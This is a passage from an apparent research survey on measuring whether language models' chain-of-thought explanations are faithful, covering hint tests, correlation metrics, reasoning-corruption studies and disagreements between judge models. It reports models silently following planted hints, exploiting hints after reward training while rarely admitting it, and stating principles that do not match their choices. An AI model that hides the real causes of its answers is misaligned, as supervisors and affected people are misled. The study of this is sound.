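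A high rate shows that a model usually discloses the causes that researchers planted, but it is little evidence that the model discloses others. A model that cites a professor's opinion might still fail to mention that an applicant's religion affected its decision. The method also misses hints that made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

### Correlating influence with mention

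The planted cause can be as small as a single word. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) used a helper model to insert words into questions. An explanation failed the test if the inserted words changed the answer but the explanation did not mention them. On a dataset of commonsense questions, the helper found such an insertion for up to 46% of the questions.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba language model. The model read a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that one cannot tell. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors. It explained this answer by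 saying that he was sweeping the ground, and did not mention the building's colour, which had made the difference.

A model could always pass this test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, which would then mention every influential word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count the insertions that had no effect. Their measure, Phi-CCT (CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test), is the correlation, across insertions, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

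Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did not change the answer | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The correlation multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

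Phi-CCT = (16 × 40 − 4 × 40) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 56 × 44) = 480 ÷ 1,986 ≈ 0.24

A test that counted only influential words would give this model 80%, because it mentioned 16 of 20. The correlation is much lower because the model also mentioned half of the words that made no difference. A reader learns fairly little from its explanations, because 29% of the words they mention were influential, compared with 20% of all the inserted words. A model that mentioned every word would have no correlation.

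A model can raise its Phi-CCT score by writing shorter explanations, even if they omit more of the influential words. If the model mentioned only 10 of the 20 influential words and 8 of the 80 others, its score would rise to 0.42. In practice, Siegel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B scored higher when they asked it to be concise. The score also depends on how often insertions change answers. On one of their datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. A model that mentioned 80% of influential words and 50% of the others, as in the table, would score about 0.07 on such a dataset.

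Another proposed measure, F-AUROC, does not depend on how rare influential insertions are. Researchers ask the model for explanations of several lengths and calculate how well, across all of them, mentions of the inserted words separate influential words from uninfluential ones. Scores range from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more accurate models were more faithful on every measure they considered. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which examines explanations given as an edited input, reports that faithfulness rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But in Young's hint tests, size explained almost none of the variation in faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues caution that they used commonsense tasks, where people would usually find the true reason for a correct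 answer plausible. A model that reaches its answers for reasons people would reject may behave differently.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

Once a test produces a score, developers can train models to improve it. Chen and colleagues found that training models to produce rewarded answers did not by itself make them more open. When this training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases, as Young reports.

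*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a more direct approach. The model answers a question with and without an insertion, then writes several explanations of its answer to the version with the insertion. Each explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise. Training makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. Half of the insertions in the data were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would average only 0.5.

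The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on random words and, separately, on opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The table gives their Phi-CCT scores on new questions from the training datasets and on two other datasets.

| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | After training, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
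| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The training clearly changed what the models mentioned. But the gains from training on random words almost disappeared on the other datasets, and training on one kind of insertion barely helped with the other. The inserted opinions came from a small set of templates, which may be easier to learn to recognise. The researchers also used a different method to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but those models still did not mention the insertions in their explanations.

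The scores are hard to interpret because the researchers used the untrained model to determine which insertions were influential, and did not check again as training changed the model's behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in the answers rather than greater openness.

They also detected mentions by searching each explanation for forms of the inserted word. In one of their examples, the word "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer, and the untrained model explained that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling". The program recorded no mention and gave a reward of 0. A trained version gave almost the same explanation but included the word "smilingly", and received a reward of 1. Here the model had learned to copy a word, and its explanation was no more faithful. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss paraphrases.

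### Tampering with the written reasoning

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought instead of the question. If the answer stays the same however they change the text, the model did not need the text to reach it.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought after its first sentence, its second and so on, and asked for an answer each time. They then plotted how often this matched the answer after the complete text. Their score is the area above the resulting curve:

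dependence = 1 − average share of answers that stay the same

A score of zero means that the model gives the same final answer no matter how little of the reasoning it has read. The model scored 0.44 on algebra problems, where the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and 0.02 on easy school science questions.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning. One question stated that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It evidently followed its written reasoning instead of going back to the question.

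On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than the large one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may already be confident of an answer without writing out any reasoning.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) examined the effect of difficulty more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They mainly measured the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, this share was 3.9% on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the same three sets of questions was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

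The researchers had at first corrupted numbers in the mathematics problems but statements in the others, which made the comparison slightly unfair. So they also corrupted statements in the mathematics problems, where the share rose only to 6.5%, and numbers in a harder arithmetic task, where it reached 64.5%. Among the exam subjects, which all had the same format, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Difficulty, measured by how often the model gets such questions right, explained far more of the variation than the type of corruption did.

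The size of the effect is less certain because a human check of a random sample found a share of 24% on the hard reasoning tasks, though this was still higher than on the other two sets. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was misled much less often, with shares of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. All three models are small by current standards, so it is unclear whether larger models rely on their written reasoning in the same way when a task is hard for them.

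A low share may mean that the model ignored the corrupted step, or that it noticed the error and corrected it. In the second case, the text did affect what the model wrote next, even though the answer stayed the same.

### Text that does not affect the answer

Tests of this kind measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Siegel and colleagues call this causal faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text accurately describes how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns explanatory faithfulness.

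Text can be accurate without affecting the answer. Suppose the bank's model settles on refusal while it processes an application, because the applicant's debts are 45% of her income. It then writes that 45% is above the limit and recommends refusal. If someone changes the 45% in its reasoning to 35%, the model may still recommend refusal, because it can still read the application. In that case, the original text described the decision correctly but had no effect on it. Likewise, an explanation that a model writes after its answer can be accurate, but it comes too late to affect that answer.

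Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful, but they see less reason to expect it to be. Jia and Mu likewise say that their results do not rule out an accurate account that the model does not use.

A model's answer can also depend on text that misdescribes how the model reached it. If a prompt says that a professor favors option C, the model might write a one-sided argument for C and then choose C because of that argument. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the text would pass a dependence test even though it doesn't mention the professor.

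Dependence therefore matters more to supervisors who want to catch errors by reading a model's reasoning than to an applicant who wants to know why the model rejected her. Jia and Mu found that the text has little influence on the answer on easy tasks, so supervisors may learn little from reading it. They also found that on hard tasks the model tends to follow its written mistakes, so a supervisor has to notice them before the model finishes.

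### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests work only on models whose answers are changed by hints, which happens less often with newer models. They quote Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The problem is probably less severe for models with public weights. In Young's tests of such models, hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model, though the hints were unusually blunt.

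The graded score that Mayne and colleagues propose requires no trick. An observer model sees a question and the answer that the model under test gave. It then has to predict the model's answer to a similar question. It does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

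If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is about 0.27. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations make all of the observer's predictions correct, and a negative score would mean that they lower the observer's accuracy.

The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas. Outside the dilemmas, which the researchers handled separately, the second question in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Using real records avoids the odd sentences that random insertions can produce. Five observer models made the predictions. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across the 18 models under test, which corresponds to the NSG scores of 11% to 37% mentioned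 earlier.

NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for predictions of diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall arises because models answer inconsistently, which makes them hard to predict even with good explanations. For Qwen3-32B, one of the tested models, the researchers estimated that even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. Its actual score was 35.6%.

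One of the 5–15% of explanations that misled all five observers came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in a version of the trolley problem. A vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A preference for sparing women could explain both choices, but the stated principle cannot. Each model answered each question only once, so this could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

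A more basic objection is that an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing the process behind it, as the schoolbook account of addition does. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with explanations from other model families lends this objection some support. Those explanations could describe the tested model's reasoning only by coincidence, but they achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from the model's own explanations. For the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families.

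Most of the gain thus seems to come from sensible reasons for the answer that any capable model could supply. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family, are better evidence that models have some information about their own decisions. It would be reasonable to treat NSG as a measure of how much explanations help with prediction, and only this remainder as evidence of faithfulness in the stricter sense.

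The measure can also penalise a true explanation. The lender in the earlier example has a 40% debt limit and a separate rule about missed payments. An applicant with debts of 41% and two missed payments is told, correctly, that her debts were above the limit. An observer who read this explanation would probably predict that the model would accept her at 39%. The model would still refuse her because of the missed payments, so the explanation would count as misleading.

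## Whether faithfulness measures agree with each other

Faithfulness rates from different hint tests are hard to compare because the tests use different hints, models and scoring. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) kept the responses fixed and changed only the scoring.

The responses came from the hint tests in *Lie to Me*, for which Young ran 12 open-weight models 5,976 times on plain questions and 35,856 times on questions with a hint. Leaving aside the hint that merely reordered the options, the models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 10,276 cases. Young classified each of these responses in three ways:

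- A program searched the chain of thought for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint.
- The same program ran first, and a panel of three judge models then voted on the responses without a match.
- A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, read every response and decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer or was only mentioned in passing.

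Pattern matching gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, pattern matching plus the panel gave 82.6%, and the single judge gave 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is the least certain, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The other two rates match their breakdowns, so comparing them is more reliable.

### Agreement beyond chance

The gap between the panel method and the single judge depended heavily on the type of hint. It was 43.4 percentage points for a professor's opinion, which Young calls a sycophancy hint, and 2.9 points for a hint about the grading system.

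| Hint | Responses | Patterns plus panel | Single judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The formula is:

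kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the professor's opinion, both methods accepted 1,095 of the 2,034 responses and both rejected 54, so they agreed on 56.5%. But the panel method accepted about 97% of responses and the single judge about 54%. Two classifiers that accepted responses at random at these rates would agree about 53.8% of the time (0.97 × 0.54 + 0.03 × 0.46). Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.538) ÷ (1 − 0.538) ≈ 0.06. Almost all the disagreements were over responses that only the panel method accepted: there were 883 of these, and 2 that only the single judge accepted.

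The choice of method also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel method, with 98.9%, but seventh under the single judge, with 68.3%. Much of its fall came from the professor's opinion, where the single judge accepted only 24.2% of its responses. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale moved only from second to first, and Seed-1.6-Flash was last under both methods. The rank correlation was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which these results contradict.

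### Mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason

Young attributes the gap to the difference between mentioning the hint in the chain of thought and presenting it as a reason for the answer. Young calls the second property dependence, but the classifiers judge it only by reading the text, whereas Lanham and colleagues measured dependence by altering the text.

Suppose the bank's model recommends approving an application. Someone then adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model recommends refusal, with this chain of thought:

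> According to the file, the branch manager expects a refusal. I will assess the application on its merits. The applicant has been in her job for only eight months and her debts are 38% of her income. Repayment is too uncertain, so I recommend refusal.

This text mentions the note, so a search for "branch manager" would find it. But it does not give the note as a reason for the refusal, which it attributes to the applicant's job and debts. It would meet both criteria if it said that the model would follow the manager's view because the manager probably knows the customer.

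The mention helps a supervisor, who learns that the note exists and can remove it and run the model again. The applicant is worse off, because she would receive a false explanation of a refusal that the note caused. The stricter criterion is therefore closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, at least in tests where researchers know that the hint changed the answer. Young determined whether the hint changed an answer by comparing one response with the hint and one without, so a few of the changes may be due to chance.

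The hint that gives a professor's opinion probably produces the largest gap between measures, because models often note the opinion and then argue for the answer themselves. Young suggests that models tend either to adopt a hint about the grading system completely or to ignore it, which leaves less room for interpretation.

### Judges with the same instructions

The difference between mentions and reasons cannot explain all of the disagreement. A response that gives the hint as a reason must also mention it, at least indirectly, so a response that meets the stricter criterion should also meet the looser one. Yet the single judge accepted 722 (40%) of the 1,791 responses that the panel method rejected. In these 722 cases, the program had found no pattern and the panel had voted no, although Young gave the panel and the single judge the same instructions.

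Some of this may be because the panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, which is probably less than the typical chain of thought for most of the models. Vague wording also contributed. The answer was in the metadata for 297 of the 722 responses, and Young gives the example of a remark that an option fits the "expected format", which the single judge took as an indirect reference to the metadata.

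*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* (2026), by researchers using a system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a similar problem. The researchers gave two judge models the same responses from DeepSeek-R1 and the same definition of faithfulness, which required the text both to mention the hint and to rely on it. The older judge, Claude 3 Opus, found much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8, and its result was close to the 39% that Chen and colleagues had published for DeepSeek-R1.

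In all three examples of disagreement that the researchers published, the judges agreed that the text mentioned the hint but differed on whether the reasoning relied on it. In one, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a question about an oral agreement and a later written contract, and noted that the metadata gave the same answer. Claude 3 Opus counted this as relying on the metadata, while Claude Opus 4.8 counted it as confirming a conclusion DeepSeek-R1 had reached independently. The researchers had no correct labels to compare against, so they could not tell which judge was right.

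Comparisons between rates may be more robust than the rates themselves. All thirty models in the Redwood experiments acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median difference was about 34 points under the full definition and 21 points when the researchers counted only mentions.

A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still be unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a judge that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the responses it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. When acknowledgements are rare, a judge can reach high agreement by marking most responses as not acknowledging the hint. Kappa corrects for this kind of distortion. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted known steps from sound reasoning and found that judge models consistently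 overestimated how complete the remaining text was.

### Different tests on the same reasoning

Disagreement can be larger still when researchers use different tests and not just different judges. Zaman and Srivastava began with a hint test on three small models, which classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful because they did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied two other tests to those same chains of thought:

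- In the filler test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. They counted the original text as faithful if the model's answer then changed.
- In the unlearning test, they adjusted the model's weights to weaken the knowledge in one reasoning step at a time. They counted the text as faithful if weakening any step changed the answer that the model gave without writing out its reasoning.

With Llama 3.2 3B, up to 60% of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed the filler test, depending on the hint and the questions. At least half of those the researchers could put through the unlearning test passed it. Gemma 3 4B had more passes on the filler test and fewer on the unlearning test, so even the choice between these two tests affects which model looks better.

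Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many texts that omit a hint are incomplete, but not unfaithful. To support this, they measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Then:

- direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = *p*(question without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning)

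The professor's opinion had an indirect effect reliably above zero for all three models on all three question sets, although the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning text therefore helped produce the answer. But this establishes only causal faithfulness, as Siegel and colleagues define it, not that the text describes the decision accurately.

They also had the models write many chains of thought for each question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the other two models. The chance of a mention hardly increased when the hint was in the metadata or when squares marked the suggested option. The result for Gemma supports the idea that a single chain of thought leaves things out for lack of space or by chance. But this does not help an applicant whose only explanation omits the factor that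 decided her case.

Scores from different kinds of test also correlate weakly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared a new measure of whether shared internal features drive the answer with existing metrics. The rank correlation was about 0.10 with metrics that alter the text, 0.25 with the unlearning test and 0.30 with a measure based on the model's internal circuits. This small comparison used one model and one dataset. By contrast, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.67 between three ways of calculating how much an answer changes after the same alteration. This suggests that the choice of formula makes little difference, but the three scores come from the same runs and would share any fault in the alteration.

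### Checking a metric against a known reason

Faithfulness metrics can agree and still be wrong, since they could share the same error. A better check is to test them on a model whose reason for an answer is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create such models by changing the facts stored in a model.

In one illustration, the researchers make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both versions should answer no, but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" correctly explains the Berlin version's answer but not the London version's. A good metric, applied to the Berlin version, should therefore score that explanation higher than "No, because London is the capital of France."

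Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which this happens causal diagnosticity:

D(*F*) = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ 1[*F*(true explanation) > *F*(false explanation)]

*F* is the metric, *n* is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If a metric ranks the true explanation higher in 61 of 100 pairs, D is 0.61. A metric giving random scores on a continuous scale would reach about 0.50.

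They tested seven metrics with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. The table shows the results for chain-of-thought explanations and for the two metrics for explanations that follow the answer.

| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Range over all eight tests |
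|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.286–0.752 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.266–0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.405–0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.509–0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318–0.939 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.005–0.077 |
| Inserting words in the question | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric. Researchers reword the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue, and if the reasoning is faithful, the answer should stay the same. Paraphrasing beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight tests, but never by much. CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, had the highest single score, but its scores varied greatly. The filler test did very well with Qwen on fact-checking,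 but with Gemma it usually gave the false explanation the higher score. No metric reliably beat chance on questions that needed several steps.

The scores near zero are misleading because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and simulatability and word insertion usually gave both explanations in a pair the same score. A metric that assigned 0 or 1 by coin toss would score only 0.25, so 0.50 is an unfair baseline for binary metrics. With Qwen on fact-checking, for example, the filler test scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.824 when it recorded how far the probability moved. The low scores therefore show that simulatability and word insertion rarely distinguish between two explanations, but they don't show that either metric favours false ones.

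The known reasons for the models' answers are also less certain than they appear from the study's design. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' beliefs through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. To check whether the changes had worked, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two explanations. The true explanation was almost always the more probable one in fact-checking, but in under half of the analogy pairs. The highest score in the table, 0.939 for CC-SHAP, comes from the analogy task, so it deserves little weight.

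Other researchers have tested metrics against different standards and also found some that give reversed results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that differ in how often they acknowledge hints. Metrics based on entropy and gradients ranked the models as expected, but one that measured whether the reasoning was necessary reversed the order. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used human labels and found that a metric based on removing reasoning steps did worse than chance. They suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can often recover the answer after losing a step, so sound reasoning gets a low score.

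### Several properties or poor instruments

These tests may disagree because faithfulness is several properties under one name, in which case they can all be accurate, or because it is one property that current tests measure badly. Young favours the first explanation, writing that the gap between classifiers "is not measurement error; it is construct divergence".

The best evidence that faithfulness measures capture several properties would be disagreement that remains when there is no measurement error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that even then, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity measures how well the importance scores in an explanation predict the change in a model's output when its input changes.

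A loan example shows how this works for two of the measures. Suppose the model gives refusal a probability of 0.90 on the full application, and one explanation cites the applicant's debts while another cites the size of the loan:

| Explanation | Probability with only the cited item | Probability without the cited item | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
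| Debts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Size of the loan | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Sufficiency favours the debts and comprehensiveness favours the size of the loan, although every probability is exact. No better instrument could remove this conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues regard faithfulness as one general relation between an explanation and a model. An evaluator still has to decide which altered inputs to compare, what change in the output would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can justify some of these choices. For example, they examine a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in the notices that lenders must send to refused applicants. They find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in that method but leaves others unresolved. This approach is more useful than adding more definitions, because it requires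 an evaluator to say what readers are supposed to learn from the explanation.

If all metrics measured one property, training a model to do better on one should usually improve the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models and four metrics that alter the reasoning text. Training on one metric improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If the metrics were unrelated, this would happen in roughly half of cases. After training on the unlearning test, scores on these four metrics and CC-SHAP improved in 47 of 55 cases. So the metrics seem to share something, although better reasoning in general could explain part of the improvement. But paraphrasing scores got worse in 8 of 12 cases after models were trained to change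 their answers when someone adds a mistake. Sun and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model sensitive to any change in the text, including harmless rewording.

Disagreement between tests meant to measure the same thing would be evidence that the tests are poor. The Redwood judges disagreed in this way with identical instructions, and so did Young's panel and single judge. The filler test's results reversed between Qwen and Gemma, which also looks more like a fault in the test than a sign that it measures a separate property. The reversal may have occurred because the models react differently to unfamiliar text.

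Both interpretations are therefore partly right, and an experiment could estimate how much each contributes. Researchers could have several judges assess every response twice, once for whether it mentions the hint and once for whether it gives the hint as a reason, and include some responses whose correct verdicts are known. If the judges agreed closely on each question but the two rates still differed, the rates would be measuring different properties. If the judges disagreed as much within each question as between the two, the larger problem would be the judging itself.

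Young recommends that researchers publish their judges' instructions and report a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single rate. A range is less misleading, but it combines differences in definition with scoring errors. Separate rates for mentions and reasons, each with the judge's error rate, would be easier to interpret.

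## Whether a definition of faithfulness needs human judgement

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi compared faithfulness metrics with labels from people, and Zaman and Srivastava compared a judge model with their own labels. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to both comparisons, because they believe that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. Their argument has three steps:

1. People cannot see how a model reached its output. If they could, they would already understand the model and would not need an explanation.
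2. People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. For the same reason, they cannot supply correct labels for training or scoring an explanation method.
3. When people rate explanations anyway, they go by how convincing the explanations seem. Their ratings measure plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out gold labels, which are answers or explanations that people have marked as correct. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but credit experts have marked her debts as the proper reason. An explanation that cites her debts would match the experts' label but misdescribe the model. Gold labels reflect what people think the model should have done, but researchers need to explain its mistakes as well as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' performance as evidence, which was the point of their imaginary heat map.

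### What people can find out about a model

The argument is right about people who only read an explanation, but less convincing about people who can run experiments. A loan officer could run the model twenty times with a sentence about an applicant's religion and twenty times without it, and find that removing the sentence turns most of the refusals into approvals. She would then know that religion made a difference, even without knowing how the model works. She could therefore reject an explanation that only the applicant's finances counted.

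She cannot confirm an explanation as easily as she can refute it. If an explanation cites debts and changing the debts changes the outcome, the model may still have combined them with another item that nobody tested. Jacovi and Goldberg note this asymmetry when they discuss their prediction assumption. One counterexample disproves faithfulness, but a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Experiments are still useful for refuting explanations.

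People may still need an explanation of a model that somebody else understands. In a logistic regression with a dozen items, the bank's engineer can calculate exactly how much each item lowered an applicant's score. The applicant can't, so she needs an explanation, and the engineer can judge whether the letter she receives is faithful. Nobody understands a large language model this well, but researchers sometimes know one fact about a model's reasoning because they arranged it. For example, Zaman and Srivastava made a model treat Berlin as the capital of France.

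The argument therefore supports a narrower rule, that impressions from reading an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness. The heading of Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline is close to this rule, as it excludes "human-judgement on the quality of interpretation", but the text below it excludes human judgement from the evaluation of faithfulness altogether.

### Rating, interpreting and setting the terms

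People do at least three jobs when they evaluate explanations. Suppose a lender tells an applicant in a letter that her income is too unstable for a loan of this size.

- Rating: a loan officer reads the letter and gives it four out of five.
- Interpreting: someone decides what the words mean, and therefore what would make them false. "Unstable" could refer to her eight months in the job, to pay that varies from month to month, or to self-employment. Until someone settles this, a tester does not know which item in the file to change.
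- Setting the terms: someone decides what counts as a reason. It might be enough for the letter to name the items that changed the outcome, or it might have to describe the steps of the calculation. Someone also has to choose the comparison, for example with the same applicant after five years in the job.

Human ratings don't belong in the definition of faithfulness, because a loan officer who rates how convincing a letter is is rating its plausibility. Such ratings could be used to measure faithfulness only if someone first showed, by other means, that they track it.

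Interpreting an explanation is mostly measurement. The definition presupposes that an explanation has a meaning, since without one it could not represent anything accurately or inaccurately. That meaning depends on how people use words, but not on whether anyone approves of the explanation. Readers can get the meaning wrong, as did the program that failed to recognise "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly". Researchers can delegate the reading to judge models, but these also make mistakes and often disagree with one another.

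Choosing the terms in which to describe a model's reasons is part of defining faithfulness. Two testers who choose different terms are asking different questions, so better measurement would not make their answers agree. The linearity assumption, for example, includes such a choice because it treats separate parts of the input as the model's reasons.

### Labels from expert readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to have people label faithfulness. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Four models had produced these chains while answering 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

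Shen and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, but they assume that unfaithful reasoning tends to leave visible signs in the text. The experts looked for signs of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model justifies an answer it has already chosen, and of spurious chains, whose steps have no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common signs were a skipped step, in about a quarter of unfaithful cases, and one-sided attention to the chosen answer, in about a fifth.

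These are signs of a weak argument, and a weak argument may still be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. For example, a text that jumps to a conclusion correctly describes a model that did the same. Some of the labels are also hard to follow. In one published example, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it never stood for anything. According to the label, the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the text contains no obvious reversal. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether the signs match what happens inside the models.

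The reported agreement between the two experts was high, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 81.0 to 97.2 across the four subjects, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The experts first labelled the texts separately. They then discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The kappa values describe the labels that resulted, so they are weak evidence of how often two people would agree without talking to each other.

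Independent raters may agree much less. In *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), six people scored 198 pieces of reasoning about photographs, with two people scoring each piece separately. The rank correlation between the two sets of faithfulness scores was only 0.44, compared with 0.67 for scores of answer correctness. "Faithfulness" has its other meaning here, whether the reasoning fits the image. This should be easier to judge than whether a text fits a hidden process, because the raters could look at the image. However, the sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so it may understate normal agreement.

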